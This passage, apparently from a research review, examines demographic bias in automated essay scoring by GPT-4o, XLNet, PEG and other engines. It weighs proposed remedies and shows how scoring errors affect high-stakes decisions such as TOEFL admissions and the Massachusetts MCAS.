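Much of the evidence on American schoolchildren comes from PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays from grades 6 to 12. Human raters scored them from 1 to 6, and the collection records the students' gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 of these essays. They gave it the human raters' scoring guide but no sample essays, and told it nothing about the students. The Hechinger Report published the results from a draft of June 2024:

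| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

GPT-4o scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower on average than human raters did, and Asian American students 1.1 points lower. The extra 0.2 is the part that matters for fairness between groups. (The Hechinger Report calls it a quarter of a point, but its rounded averages give 0.2.) A school could correct the shared loss by adding 0.9 to every score. The averages for white, Black and Hispanic students would then be about right, but the Asian American average would be 4.1, still 0.2 below the human one. The shared loss doesn't put one group behind another, but it is a serious fault if a school compares the scores with a fixed pass mark.

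Johnson and Zhang don't know why GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than other students. Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report wondered whether it had to do with high achievement, since Asian American students had the highest human scores and GPT-4o rarely gave top marks. It gave a 6 to three essays, while human raters gave a 6 to 732.

The averages fit quite well with the idea that GPT-4o shrinks the differences between essays, whoever wrote them. The Asian American average is 0.6 above the overall average in the human scores and 0.4 above it in GPT-4o's scores, as expected if GPT-4o shrank all differences to two-thirds of their size. However, the same shrinkage should have lowered Black students' scores less than white students' scores, because Black students have lower human scores in this collection. Both groups' averages fell by about 0.9, so either rounding hides a small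 difference or something else also affects the scores. Comparing Asian American students with other students who had the same human score would help to decide which.

Johnson and Zhang's *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), which came out in *Scientific Reports* later that year, appears to be the published version of this work.

The same model produced different results when the prompt included sample essays. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, an analysis for the Learning Agency, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students. The essays came from the unpublished part of a collection that the agency helped to build, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The prompt contained one sample essay for each score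 and the percentage of essays that had received that score.

In this analysis, ChatGPT's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students was 0.714 standard deviations higher than its average for Black students. This gap is between two groups' ChatGPT scores, not between ChatGPT and human raters, who also gave Black students lower scores.

Burleigh and colleagues also made a more relevant comparison, between ChatGPT's average score and the human average for each group. They found no statistically significant difference for Asian and Pacific Islander students, the group that stood out in the ETS study, or for American Indian and Alaska Native students. The differences for every other group were significant but small, and they concluded that bias was minimal. But their standard was lenient, because they treated differences below 0.5 standard deviations as unimportant in practice, five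 times the usual limit for a group.

The samples in the prompt may explain why the two results differ, but nobody has tested this on the same set of essays. ChatGPT still bunched its scores in the middle and never gave a 6, a score that GPT-4o almost never gave in the ETS study.

### Students with the same human score

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, compared student groups at equal human scores, using XLNet, a neural network that can take in longer texts than BERT. They fine-tuned it on PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. By the usual measures it did very well, with a QWK of 0.86 and an overall difference of −0.01 standard deviations. The table shows how much higher or lower XLNet scored one group than another at equal human scores.

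| Comparison | Difference (SDs) |
|---|---|
| Female minus male | +0.06 |
| Asian minus white | +0.07 |
| Hispanic minus white | −0.06 |
| Black minus white | −0.07 |
| Low-income minus other students | −0.10 |
| English learners minus other students | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities minus other students | −0.07 |

Kwako and Ormerod count only the female–male and Black–white differences as statistically significant. They say XLNet magnified differences already present in the human scores. All the effects are small, but Kwako and Ormerod point out that even a small effect on a high school exit exam can keep some students from graduating.

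XLNet scored Asian American students slightly higher than human raters did, while GPT-4o scored them lower on essays from the same collection. According to The Hechinger Report, a BERT-based engine from a 2021 competition also scored Asian American students' answers on a reading test higher than human raters did.

Differences as small as XLNet's could also arise without any bias in the engine, because matching students on noisy human scores makes the higher-scoring group look favoured. The expected size of this effect is:

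apparent difference = (1 − reliability of the human scores) × true difference between the groups

In PERSUADE, two raters had a QWK of 0.745 with each other, which implies a reliability of about 0.85 for their combined score. If two groups truly differed by half a standard deviation, even a perfect engine would show an apparent difference of 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.07, which is the size of XLNet's Black–white difference. XLNet may still be biased, but single human scores can't show whether a difference this small comes from the engine or from error in the human scores.

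Family income may deserve more attention than it gets. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang, Raković and colleagues tested nine engines on 20,626 PERSUADE essays for bias by gender, ethnicity, income, disability and English learner status. The engines showed bias by income most often. Engines built for a single question were generally more accurate than engines built to work on new questions, but they showed income bias more often.

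### English learners

Huang and Wilson's study of third and fourth graders is useful because it included many English learners, who made up 32% of the third graders and 46% of the fourth graders. The children read short texts and then wrote about national parks or crabs, and the total score ran from 6 to 30. All four engines agreed less well with the human rater on English learners' essays than on other students' essays. The LLM figures come from the prompt that included sample essays.

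| Engine | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

PEG, the feature-based engine with deep learning added, was the most accurate for both English learners and other children, but it also had the widest gap in accuracy between the two groups. On average, its scores for English learners were 0.7 points further from the human score than those for other children.

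The LLMs' errors were not significantly larger for English learners. QWK may be lower for this group because the same errors give a lower QWK when a group's scores are less spread out. GPT-4o's squared errors were almost equal in the two groups, so this effect would explain its whole QWK gap if randomly pairing human and machine scores produced errors about a fifth smaller among English learners.

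PEG looked worse than the LLMs on the plain comparison, but the LLMs looked worse in a third check, when Huang and Wilson adjusted for the scores humans gave the children. After that adjustment, being an English learner explained an additional 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the size of the LLMs' errors, which was statistically significant. For PEG it explained 0.6%, which was not significant.

These measures give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they can't show whether any engine scored English learners too high or too low. The benchmark is also weak, because a second person scored only 57 of the 541 essays.

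### Disability and dialect

Evidence on disability is much weaker. XLNet's difference of −0.07 for students with disabilities was not statistically significant, and it varied by question. It was −0.35 on an essay about community service but slightly positive on several others. PERSUADE also records only whether a student has a disability, not which one. Dyslexia, poor eyesight and a physical difficulty with typing could affect essays quite differently, and an average over all of them might hide a large effect on a few students. *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues, 2016) studied college students with learning disabilities or ADHD, so its results don't show how engines score younger children or students with other disabilities.

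All the comparisons of Black and white students above use recorded ethnicity, and none measured whether an essay contained features of African American English or any other dialect. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for dialect because many Black students write school essays in standard English, so a penalty that fell only on dialect features would be diluted in the average for Black students. Human scorers might also penalize the same features, in which case comparing machine scores with human scores would not reveal the penalty.

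### The results side by side

The table shows the clearest contrasts. GPT-4o scored Asian American students lower relative to human raters when it had only the scoring guide, but XLNet did not on essays from the same collection. On the TOEFL, e-rater scored Chinese and Korean speakers higher relative to human raters, while Gemma scored them lower. A finding about one engine is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same test. The comparisons also use human scores in different ways, so the sizes in the last column can't be compared directly.

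| Engine and essays | Group | Result | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-rater, GRE issue essays (Wendler and Bridgeman) | Mainland China | Higher, by 0.45 points | Machine minus human |
| e-rater, GRE argument essays (Wendler and Bridgeman) | African American | Lower, by about 0.2 points | Machine minus human |
| e-rater, TOEFL (TOEFL Resources) | Chinese and Korean test takers; Arabic and Hindi speakers | Higher for the Chinese and Korean groups, lower for the Arabic and Hindi groups | Machine minus human |
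| Fine-tuned Gemma, TOEFL (*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*) | German, French and Hindi speakers; Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Chinese speakers | Higher for the German, French and Hindi groups, lower for the other four | Other essays in the same human band |
| GPT-4o with scoring guide only, PERSUADE (The Hechinger Report) | Asian American | Lower, by an extra 0.2 points | Machine minus human, relative to other groups |
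| GPT-4o with sample essays, US school essays (Burleigh and colleagues) | Asian and Pacific Islander | No significant difference | Machine minus human |
| XLNet, PERSUADE (Kwako and Ormerod) | Black | Lower, by 0.07 SDs | White students with the same human score |
| PEG, grades 3 and 4 (Huang and Wilson) | English learners | Less accurate, direction unknown | Size of the error |

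## What causes the group differences, and can they be reduced?

Group differences in an engine's scores can arise in at least four ways. The raters who scored the training essays may have been biased. The training set may include too few essays from the group. The engine may take marks off for style when only content should count. Or it may detect clues to who the writer is and use them in scoring. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, adding essays by English learners won't help if the raters marked those essays unfairly.

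### Biased human scores

There is little direct evidence that engines learn bias from their human raters, because comparing engine scores with human scores can't reveal a bias that both contain. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and Huang's study of writing tests, in which the scoring system had no distinct bias against English learners but reproduced biases in the human scores.

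Kwako and Ormerod accept that XLNet could be fairer than the raters, even though it slightly magnified the gaps between groups. Testing this would require questions known to be unbiased, and no public collection of essays includes any.

Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender or language in their French engines, either on the main collection or on the new essays, which each had at least nine raters. This is reassuring about that exam, though the same caveat about shared bias applies.

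### Too few essays from a group

Training reduces an engine's average error over all the essays, so each group influences the engine in proportion to its size. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for English learners on California's state science test, where students answer in a few words or sentences. Only 3.76% of the English learners' answers earned a high score, and these high-scoring answers made up less than 1% of answers from all students. A training set of 10,000 might contain 60 of them, and an engine could score all 60 inaccurately with almost no effect on its average error. It would learn what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers, and might treat their phrasing as a sign of knowledge.

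Wang and colleagues call the result bias amplification:

bias amplification = gap between the groups' high-score rates in the engine's scores − the same gap in the human scores

Suppose raters give high scores to 4% of English learners and 20% of other students, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the engine gives high scores to 2% and 20%, the gap is 18 points. The amplification is only 2 points, but half as many English learners receive high scores.

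Guo and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with answers from the same state test. For each of 21 eighth-grade questions, they fine-tuned BERT on four equally large sets of answers: one by English learners only, one by other students only, one with the natural mix and one with equal numbers of each. On the six questions with about 30,000 answers each by English learners, the median gap between the two groups was 0.54 points in the human scores, on a scale of 0 to 2, and 0.55 in the scores from the engine trained only on other students' answers. This suggests that a shortage of English learners' answers in the training data does not always lead to under-scoring.

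Both results could be right, because lower scores for a group's best students may barely change the group's average. If an engine took a full point off every high-scoring English learner's score, the group's average would fall by less than 0.04 points. Some of Guo and colleagues' statistical tests were also very weak. They had only five questions with about 1,000 answers by English learners, and with five pairs of gaps to compare, their test can't give a significant result however large the differences are.

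Having few training essays from a group doesn't explain much of the pattern by race in an ETS study. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small DeBERTa model on 10,875 PERSUADE essays, of which white students wrote 47%, Hispanic students 28% and Asian students 4%. The model scored every group higher than human raters did, by 0.15 standard deviations for white students, 0.16 for Asian students and 0.17 for Hispanic students. The difference from white students was therefore slightly larger for Hispanic students than for Asian students, even though Asian students wrote far fewer of the training essays.

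### Penalties for style

Researchers isolate the effect of style by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing how it is written. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*) wrote correct answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They made three altered versions of each answer: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They instructed two LLMs to score the original and altered answers from 1 to 10 without penalising grammar, style or non-standard English.

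The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made almost no difference to scores for programming answers and little difference to maths scores, where the only significant loss was 0.40 points when Qwen graded answers with non-native phrasing. Wording seems to have little effect on the models' scores when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

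I'd treat the essay figures as an upper estimate of the unfairness, because rewriting an answer in slang leaves an equation unchanged but may make an argument vaguer. Nobody scored the altered essays by hand, so it is also unclear whether human raters with the same instructions would have been any fairer.

Two studies suggest where such a penalty might come from, though neither had LLMs score essays. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers use to train LLMs to give answers that people prefer. These models often ranked text in African American Language below equivalent text in mainstream English, and they were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for text in African American Language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six LLMs tested favoured standard English continuations even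 for passages written in African American English. An LLM with that preference might well mark down essays written in the dialect.

Whether a style penalty is a bias depends on what the test is meant to measure. Grammar errors should lower the score on a writing test that awards points for standard English, but not on a science test.

Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, estimate how much style matters to the gap between richer and poorer students. In their collection of persuasive essays by American middle and high school students, the better-off students scored 0.67 points higher on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each essay several times, changing the wording, sentence structure and grammar but keeping the argument. They also trained one model to predict the human scores of better-off students and another to predict those of poorer students, so that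 they could estimate scores for the rewritten essays. This let them split the gap into three parts:

score gap = difference in content + difference in style + difference in scoring rules

Content accounts for 69% of the gap (about 0.46 points) and style for 26% (0.17 points). The remaining 5% (about 0.03 points) is the difference between the two models' predictions for the same essays by poorer students. This small remainder is the closest measure here of raters treating poorer students differently. It excludes any penalty that raters apply to everyone for phrasing that poorer students use more often, because that counts as style.

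The split describes human scores, though an engine that closely imitates them would show a similar split. It assumes that the effects of content and style add together, but a clumsy sentence can make a good point look weak. It also assumes that the LLM didn't improve any arguments while rewriting them. The style share rises from around 25% in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11, so even if the overall split is right, it doesn't hold for every class.

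### Clues to who the writer is

#### Experiments with labels

The simplest way to test whether a model treats writers differently is to give it the same essay with different descriptions of the student. Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac did this with ChatGPT 3.5. Scores rose when the prompt told the model to consider race, but they did not differ significantly between students described as Black and students described as white. A significant difference appeared only when the description implied race without stating it. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, presents the study as clear evidence of racial bias, but these results are more mixed.

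*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs can pass tests of overt bias and still make biased associations. A model that treats the words "Black" and "white" alike may therefore still be unfair.

Such a test needs more than one essay. In an example from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay higher when the prompt called the student white instead of Black. But LLM scores vary between runs, so a single pair of scores could differ by chance.

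*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference paper from March 2026, reports a much larger experiment, in which adding students' demographic details raised scores by an average of 2.2 points out of 100 and adding a rubric lowered them by 3.0. The writing came from 652 adolescents in a mental health trial, who had answered questions about personal growth and their social and emotional lives. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each student's writing with and without the rubric, and with and without the demographic details.

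The paper describes the increase as a possible overcorrection in favour of marginalised students, or "fairness inflation", but the results for individual groups don't fit that description very well. Hispanic students gained 1.75 points and white students gained 1.73, while the changes for Black and Asian students were not significant. The models may have tended to give higher scores when the prompt described the writer, whatever the description said. The researchers also compared each student's score with and without a description, and never attributed the same writing to two differently described students. They invented the students' religion and socioeconomic status because the original trial hadn't recorded them.

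All of these experiments are a poor model of ordinary scoring, where the engine gets an essay with no description of the student. A label is a far stronger signal than anything in the writing. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a Stanford study of four LLMs' feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, labels for race, gender, motivation or disability often changed the feedback about ten times as much as the students' true characteristics did. According to JBHE's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*, the models praised essays more when the writer was labeled Black and criticized the argument more when the writer was labeled white.

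Label experiments can also understate a problem if developers have trained the model to be careful when somebody mentions race. They are most relevant when a teacher tells a chatbot about a student before asking for a score, or when software passes on a student's profile.

Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *genai is racist period*, put the clue inside an essay about preparing to study by changing the student's choice of music from classical to rap. This is closer to what an engine receives in practice. But a lower score for rap need not involve a guess about race, since the model might associate classical music with concentration.

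#### Can engines guess, and does it matter?

Engines are better at detecting some student characteristics than others. Wang and colleagues compared science answers that had the same human score. Given one answer from an English learner and one from another student, a simple classifier using BERT's internal numbers would correctly pick out the English learner's about 80% of the time. Race is much harder to detect. Badola and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model to identify it from PERSUADE essays, and the model was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 44% for always answering "white".

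An engine that could work out a student's background may not use that information. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether they could predict a student's group from the internal numbers that XLNet used for scoring. They froze the trained network and replaced its final scoring step with one trained to predict the group. The predictions were mostly poor, with a kappa below 0.4 for every group on nearly every question. The exception was English learner status on an essay about distance learning, where kappa was 0.75.

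If such guesses caused the bias, the bias should be largest where the guesses are most accurate. XLNet scored English learners 0.28 standard deviations below other students with the same human score on the distance learning essay. But the difference was 0.33 on an essay about the "face" on Mars, where the guesses were no better than chance, and 0.31 on one about a cowboy, where kappa was only 0.14. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, but they don't suggest that bias increases with the accuracy of the guesses.

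Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, found a link between GPT-4o's recognition of writers' first-language background and its scoring errors. They had GPT-4o guess the background of 5,592 PERSUADE writers and, in separate sessions, score their essays. When the guess was right, the average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When the guess was wrong or the model was unsure, it was 0.04 points smaller. They found no clear link for gender, which GPT-4o guessed for only 8% of the essays.

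I don't think this shows that recognising a non-native speaker makes GPT-4o score less accurately. The writers it recognised were presumably those whose English was most obviously non-native, and their essays may be harder to score for that reason alone. Two-thirds of the non-native speakers also wrote on a single topic, distance learning, and the direction of the difference varied between topics. GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker about 82% of the time, less often than the 90% it would have achieved by always answering "native".

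A better test would remove the information about a student's group and see whether the scores change. Kwako and Ormerod suggest removing whatever predicts the group from the network's internal numbers. They expect this might make the scores somewhat less accurate, since clues to a student's background can overlap with signs of good writing.

### Remedies

#### Balanced training samples

When an engine is trained on too few essays from a group, developers can add more or give the group a larger share of the training set. Guo and colleagues found that a larger share can backfire when data are short. On ten of their questions, only about 200 English learners had answered, so every training set was small.

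| Scorer | Median gap between groups | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.49 | |
| Engine, natural mix | 0.47 | 76% |
| Engine, equal numbers | 0.37 | 76% |
| Engine, other students only | 0.43 | 74% |
| Engine, English learners only | 0.14 | 54% |

Training the engine on equal numbers of answers from English learners and other students narrowed the score gap between the groups to well below the gap in human scores, but did not make the engine more accurate. If the human scores were right, the engine's scores understated a real difference in what students knew about science. One likely reason the gap narrowed is that few of the English learners' answers had high scores, so an engine trained on more of them learned to give fewer high scores to all students.

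Another approach is to keep the same essays and change how the model is trained. In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) pair essays by native speakers with essays of similar quality by second-language writers, and train the network to represent the two essays in each pair similarly. They report 39.9% less bias against highly proficient second-language writers and better overall accuracy. Fan and Yun are at a high school in Georgia, and it would be good for a testing company to try the method on its own essays.

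#### Synthetic essays

Collecting real essays from a small group is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried generating them with an LLM. Wang and colleagues' method restates the scientific content of a fluent student's high-scoring answer in the style of an English learner. A second program then discards results that don't resemble real students' answers. The researchers report less under-scoring of high-scoring English learners, with gains similar to those from adding real answers. The method depends on the LLM imitating English learners accurately, and if it caricatures their writing, the scoring engine could learn the wrong patterns.

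Badola and colleagues tried something similar for race. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays by students from one racial group, asked the models to infer the group, and had them write new essays in the same style at a given score. They then added about 1,200 to 3,000 synthetic essays to the training set, none for white students. The table gives the machine score minus the human score, in standard deviations.

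| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' only | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, race guessed correctly | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, race guessed wrongly | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o, race guessed correctly | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
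| Plus GPT-4o, race guessed wrongly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The synthetic essays brought every group within the usual limit of 0.10, but the groups were no closer to one another than before, and the figure for white students fell as well. Badola and colleagues describe the method as mitigating bias, but it corrected a general tendency to score too high, which the developers could have removed by subtracting a constant. Synthetic essays for which the LLM had inferred the wrong race worked about as well as the others, so the benefit can't have depended on correctly identifying the race of the student whose style was being imitated.

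The other ETS study found a clearer improvement for one group. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, trained separate engines for seven PERSUADE questions. Engines trained only on student essays tended to score Asian and Pacific Islander students much higher than the raters did. Adding GPT-generated essays to the training data reduced this gap on all seven questions, for instance from more than 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.1 on a question about driverless cars. The test sets included only 15 to 43 essays by these students per question, so each figure is rough, but the reduction across all seven questions is stronger evidence than any single figure.

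Zhang and colleagues had the models write similar numbers of these synthetic essays at each of the six score levels, without imitating any particular group. The students' essays included very few at levels 1, 5 and 6, so the engines may simply have needed more examples of very good and very bad writing.

Adding synthetic essays sometimes made scoring less accurate. With all the student essays in the training set, adding GPT-4's essays raised QWK on five questions and lowered it on two, always by less than 0.02. Adding GPT-4o's lowered it on six of the seven, and on one question it fell from 0.77 to 0.61, well below the usual minimum of 0.70. The synthetic essays' scores were the levels that the researchers had asked for, and nobody had checked them. When the engines trained only on student essays scored GPT-4's essays, their QWK with those intended levels was between 0.29 and 0.69, so a rater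 might not give a 5 to an essay that GPT-4 wrote as a 5.

#### Changed prompts

The label experiments are a good reason to leave the student's name, race and other details out of the prompt, which is easy to do. Telling the model to be fair is less dependable. The two models that Jadhav and colleagues tested took marks off for informal language despite explicit instructions not to. The researchers call this a failure of prompt-based debiasing, but they never ran the same essays without the instructions, so the instructions may have reduced the penalty without removing it.

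*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compares prompting with "steering", in which researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers as it runs. Steering changed the models' preference for standard English more than prompting did, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a school using a commercial chatbot doesn't have. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the sample essays in the prompt from students of different backgrounds, but they didn't test this.

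#### Adjusting the scores

Developers can also leave the engine alone and correct its scores afterwards. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends using a small set of human-scored essays to estimate how harsh or lenient an LLM is on each trait, then correcting every student's score accordingly. This requires little human scoring. It also treats all students alike, which means it can't remove a difference between groups.

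Using a different correction for each group could reduce the differences. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) raises the possibility of adjusting cut-off points to reduce bias, particularly for English learners. For example, if an engine that rounds up at 3.5 scored English learners too low, lowering the cut-off to 3.4 for them alone would change a 3.45 from a 3 to a 4. Developers could choose cut-offs that bring the group's average machine score into line with its average human score.

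The ethical objection to adjusting scores by group is that two students could hand in identical essays and get different scores because of the group they belong to. A correction based on an average would also help some students whom the engine had scored accurately, and do too little for others whom it had badly under-scored. The difference between groups might come only from random error in the human scores, as XLNet's might, in which case the adjustment would itself introduce bias.

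Adjusting scores by group also raises a legal objection. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban doesn't cover school tests, but a state that adjusted essay scores by race could expect a challenge under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Defenders of the adjustment could reply that it corrects a faulty scoring system rather than favouring anyone, but they would have to show that the human raters' scores were right.

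## What decisions rest on machine scores, and what happens when they are wrong?

A student can ignore a machine score that is one point too low on a practice draft, but the same error on a language test can keep an applicant from getting a university place or a visa. Testing bodies don't always use more human scoring when the stakes are higher.

| Decision | Programme | Who scores the writing |
|---|---|---|
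| Classroom grades | Writable and similar tools | Machine suggests a score, teacher decides |
| School and district ratings | Massachusetts state tests, grades 3–8 | Machine, plus a person on 10% of essays |
| School and district ratings | Massachusetts state tests, grade 10 | Machine and a person on every essay |
| High school graduation | New Jersey exit exams | Machine alone on about 90% of essays |
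| University admission, placement in English classes | TOEFL | Machine on most responses, people on some |
| Graduate school admission | GRE | A person and e-rater |
| University places, jobs and residency | PTE Academic | Machine, with a person also scoring the essay's content |
| Australian visas and professional registration | TOEFL iBT Australia | Machine and a person on every response |

### State tests

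The Massachusetts figures come from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE). People also score any essay that the engine can't handle. (The high school answers that two people score are in maths and science.)

Massachusetts uses its test results to judge how much progress each school and district is making (Massachusetts DESE, *2025 Assessment and Accountability Results*, 2025). Individual students have less at stake than they used to, because 2025 was the first year in decades in which high school students did not need a qualifying score to graduate (Spencer-East Brookfield Regional School District, 2025).

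New Jersey still has exit exams. The education technology vendor ClassCloud quotes state spokesperson Michael Yaple as saying that, even before the state adopted a new adaptive format, about 90% of essays on those exams and the state's other tests were scored only by machine. If that is right, a New Jersey student's diploma can depend on an essay that no person has scored. In Massachusetts, a person scores every grade 10 essay, although the test no longer decides who graduates.

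### Admissions and visas

Before ETS introduced a new TOEFL on January 21, 2026, a human rater and a scoring engine both scored every written response. According to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025), human raters in the new test intervene when the engine's confidence in a score is low, and they regularly review a random sample of other responses. ETS tells teachers in *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) that its engine will score the writing and that people train and oversee it.

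It is unclear how many responses people still score. The manual also says that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, which could mean that everyone gets some human scoring. But the blog TOEFL Resources quotes another ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" and people review a sample. The blog's author later asked ETS about this and got the impression that no person will ever score some responses.

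Manna and colleagues report that the engine's scores for 1,914 written responses had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, while the two human ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. A third human rater as consistent as the first two would probably have a correlation of about 0.88 with the same average, so the engine does slightly worse than another person would, even though its correlation is higher than the one between the two human ratings.

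Universities set minimum TOEFL scores for admission. According to WTOP's *The Complete Guide to the TOEFL* (2026), George Mason University in Virginia requires an overall 4.5 on the new scale of 1 to 6 and, except for engineering and computing applicants, at least 4.0 in each section. Scores move in half-point steps, so an engine that wrongly gives a 3.5 instead of a 4.0 in writing can keep out a history applicant with excellent scores in the other sections.

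Under ETS's *2026-2027 TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin* (2026), applicants can pay for specialists to review their writing score within 30 days of the test, but not if they have already asked ETS to send their scores to an institution. The test fee includes four score reports, whose recipients applicants must choose by the evening before the test. Applicants who use these reports therefore seem to give up the chance of a review without having seen their scores.

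*Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (ETS, 2026) states that GRE essays receive a score from e-rater, ETS's automated scoring program. The admissions adviser Inspira Advantage (2026) also lists a trained human rater. The ETS document doesn't explain how the two scores are combined. In 2014 ETS used e-rater only to check the human score, but by 2020 it described averaging the two. The method matters to candidates whose writing e-rater tends to misjudge, because averaging makes e-rater's score part of the final one.

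Pearson now uses more human scoring on PTE Academic. Since 2025, people as well as the machine have marked the content of seven question types, including the essay, according to Arno's *PTE Scoring*, a guide from a test-preparation company. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says these markers use the same rating scales as the machine and see nothing about the candidate except the response. If the marker's score differs from the machine's, a second person gets involved.

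Australia does not yet accept the new TOEFL for visas. It accepts tests taken before the January 2026 change and a separate version, TOEFL iBT Australia, which keeps the old questions. Stabler-Havener, writing for ETS, says this version also keeps the old scoring method. ETS says people in Australia need English scores for purposes including student visas, skilled migration and professional registration. Australia's Department of Home Affairs was reviewing the new test in March 2026, according to ETS Japan's *For Students Considering Study at Universities in Australia* (2026). The delay may have nothing to do with the scoring engine, since ETS changed the questions and the score scale at the same time.

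### How a pass mark magnifies small errors

An invented example shows how many students a small error can affect. Suppose 10,000 students take a writing test with a pass mark of 50 out of 100, and their true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. About 8,410 of them deserve to pass.

One engine scores every student 1 point too low. Another is right on average but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. A third scores students 1 point too low on average and also makes random errors of that size.

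| Engine | Deserve to pass but fail | Deserve to fail but pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point too severe | 250 | 0 |
| Random error | 610 | 350 |
| Both | 790 | 270 |

None of these engines is bad by the usual standards, and a single human rater might do no better. A shift of 1 point is 0.1 standard deviations, within the overall limit of 0.15, and the scores with random error still correlate at 0.89 with the true scores. Random error wrongly fails more students than it wrongly passes because more students are just above the pass mark than just below it.

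If the group also includes 1,000 English learners whose true scores average 55, with the same spread, the engine with only random error passes about 673 of them. If it also scores English learners, but no one else, 2 points too low, it passes about 606, so 67 more fail. Yet the average machine score for all 11,000 students falls by less than 0.2 points, or 0.02 standard deviations.

The same 2-point shift would fail about 52 in every 1,000 of the other students. It would fail a larger share of English learners because more of them score close to the pass mark.

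TOEFL candidates can retake the test as often as they can afford to, at least three days apart, and ETS also reports their best section scores from the past two years. Someone who fails through bad luck will probably pass on another attempt, though so will some people who don't deserve to. Retakes help less when an engine scores a whole group too low, because it is likely to score the same person too low every time.

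### The Massachusetts scoring fault

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state test, the MCAS, didn't fit their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, read three of the essays and judged that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

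Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that, according to DESE, about 1,400 of 750,000 scores were wrong because of a "temporary technical issue". The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and DESE rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly chosen batches. DESE said the issue was resolved in early August, before the state published its official results at the end of September.

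DESE said an average of one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts. That conflicts with the total of 1,400 essays, which works out to nearly ten per district.

ClassCloud reports that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine took off points without good reason, for example when students quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. Missing quotation marks could justify some deduction under standard English conventions, but not a 0 for an essay that deserved a 6.

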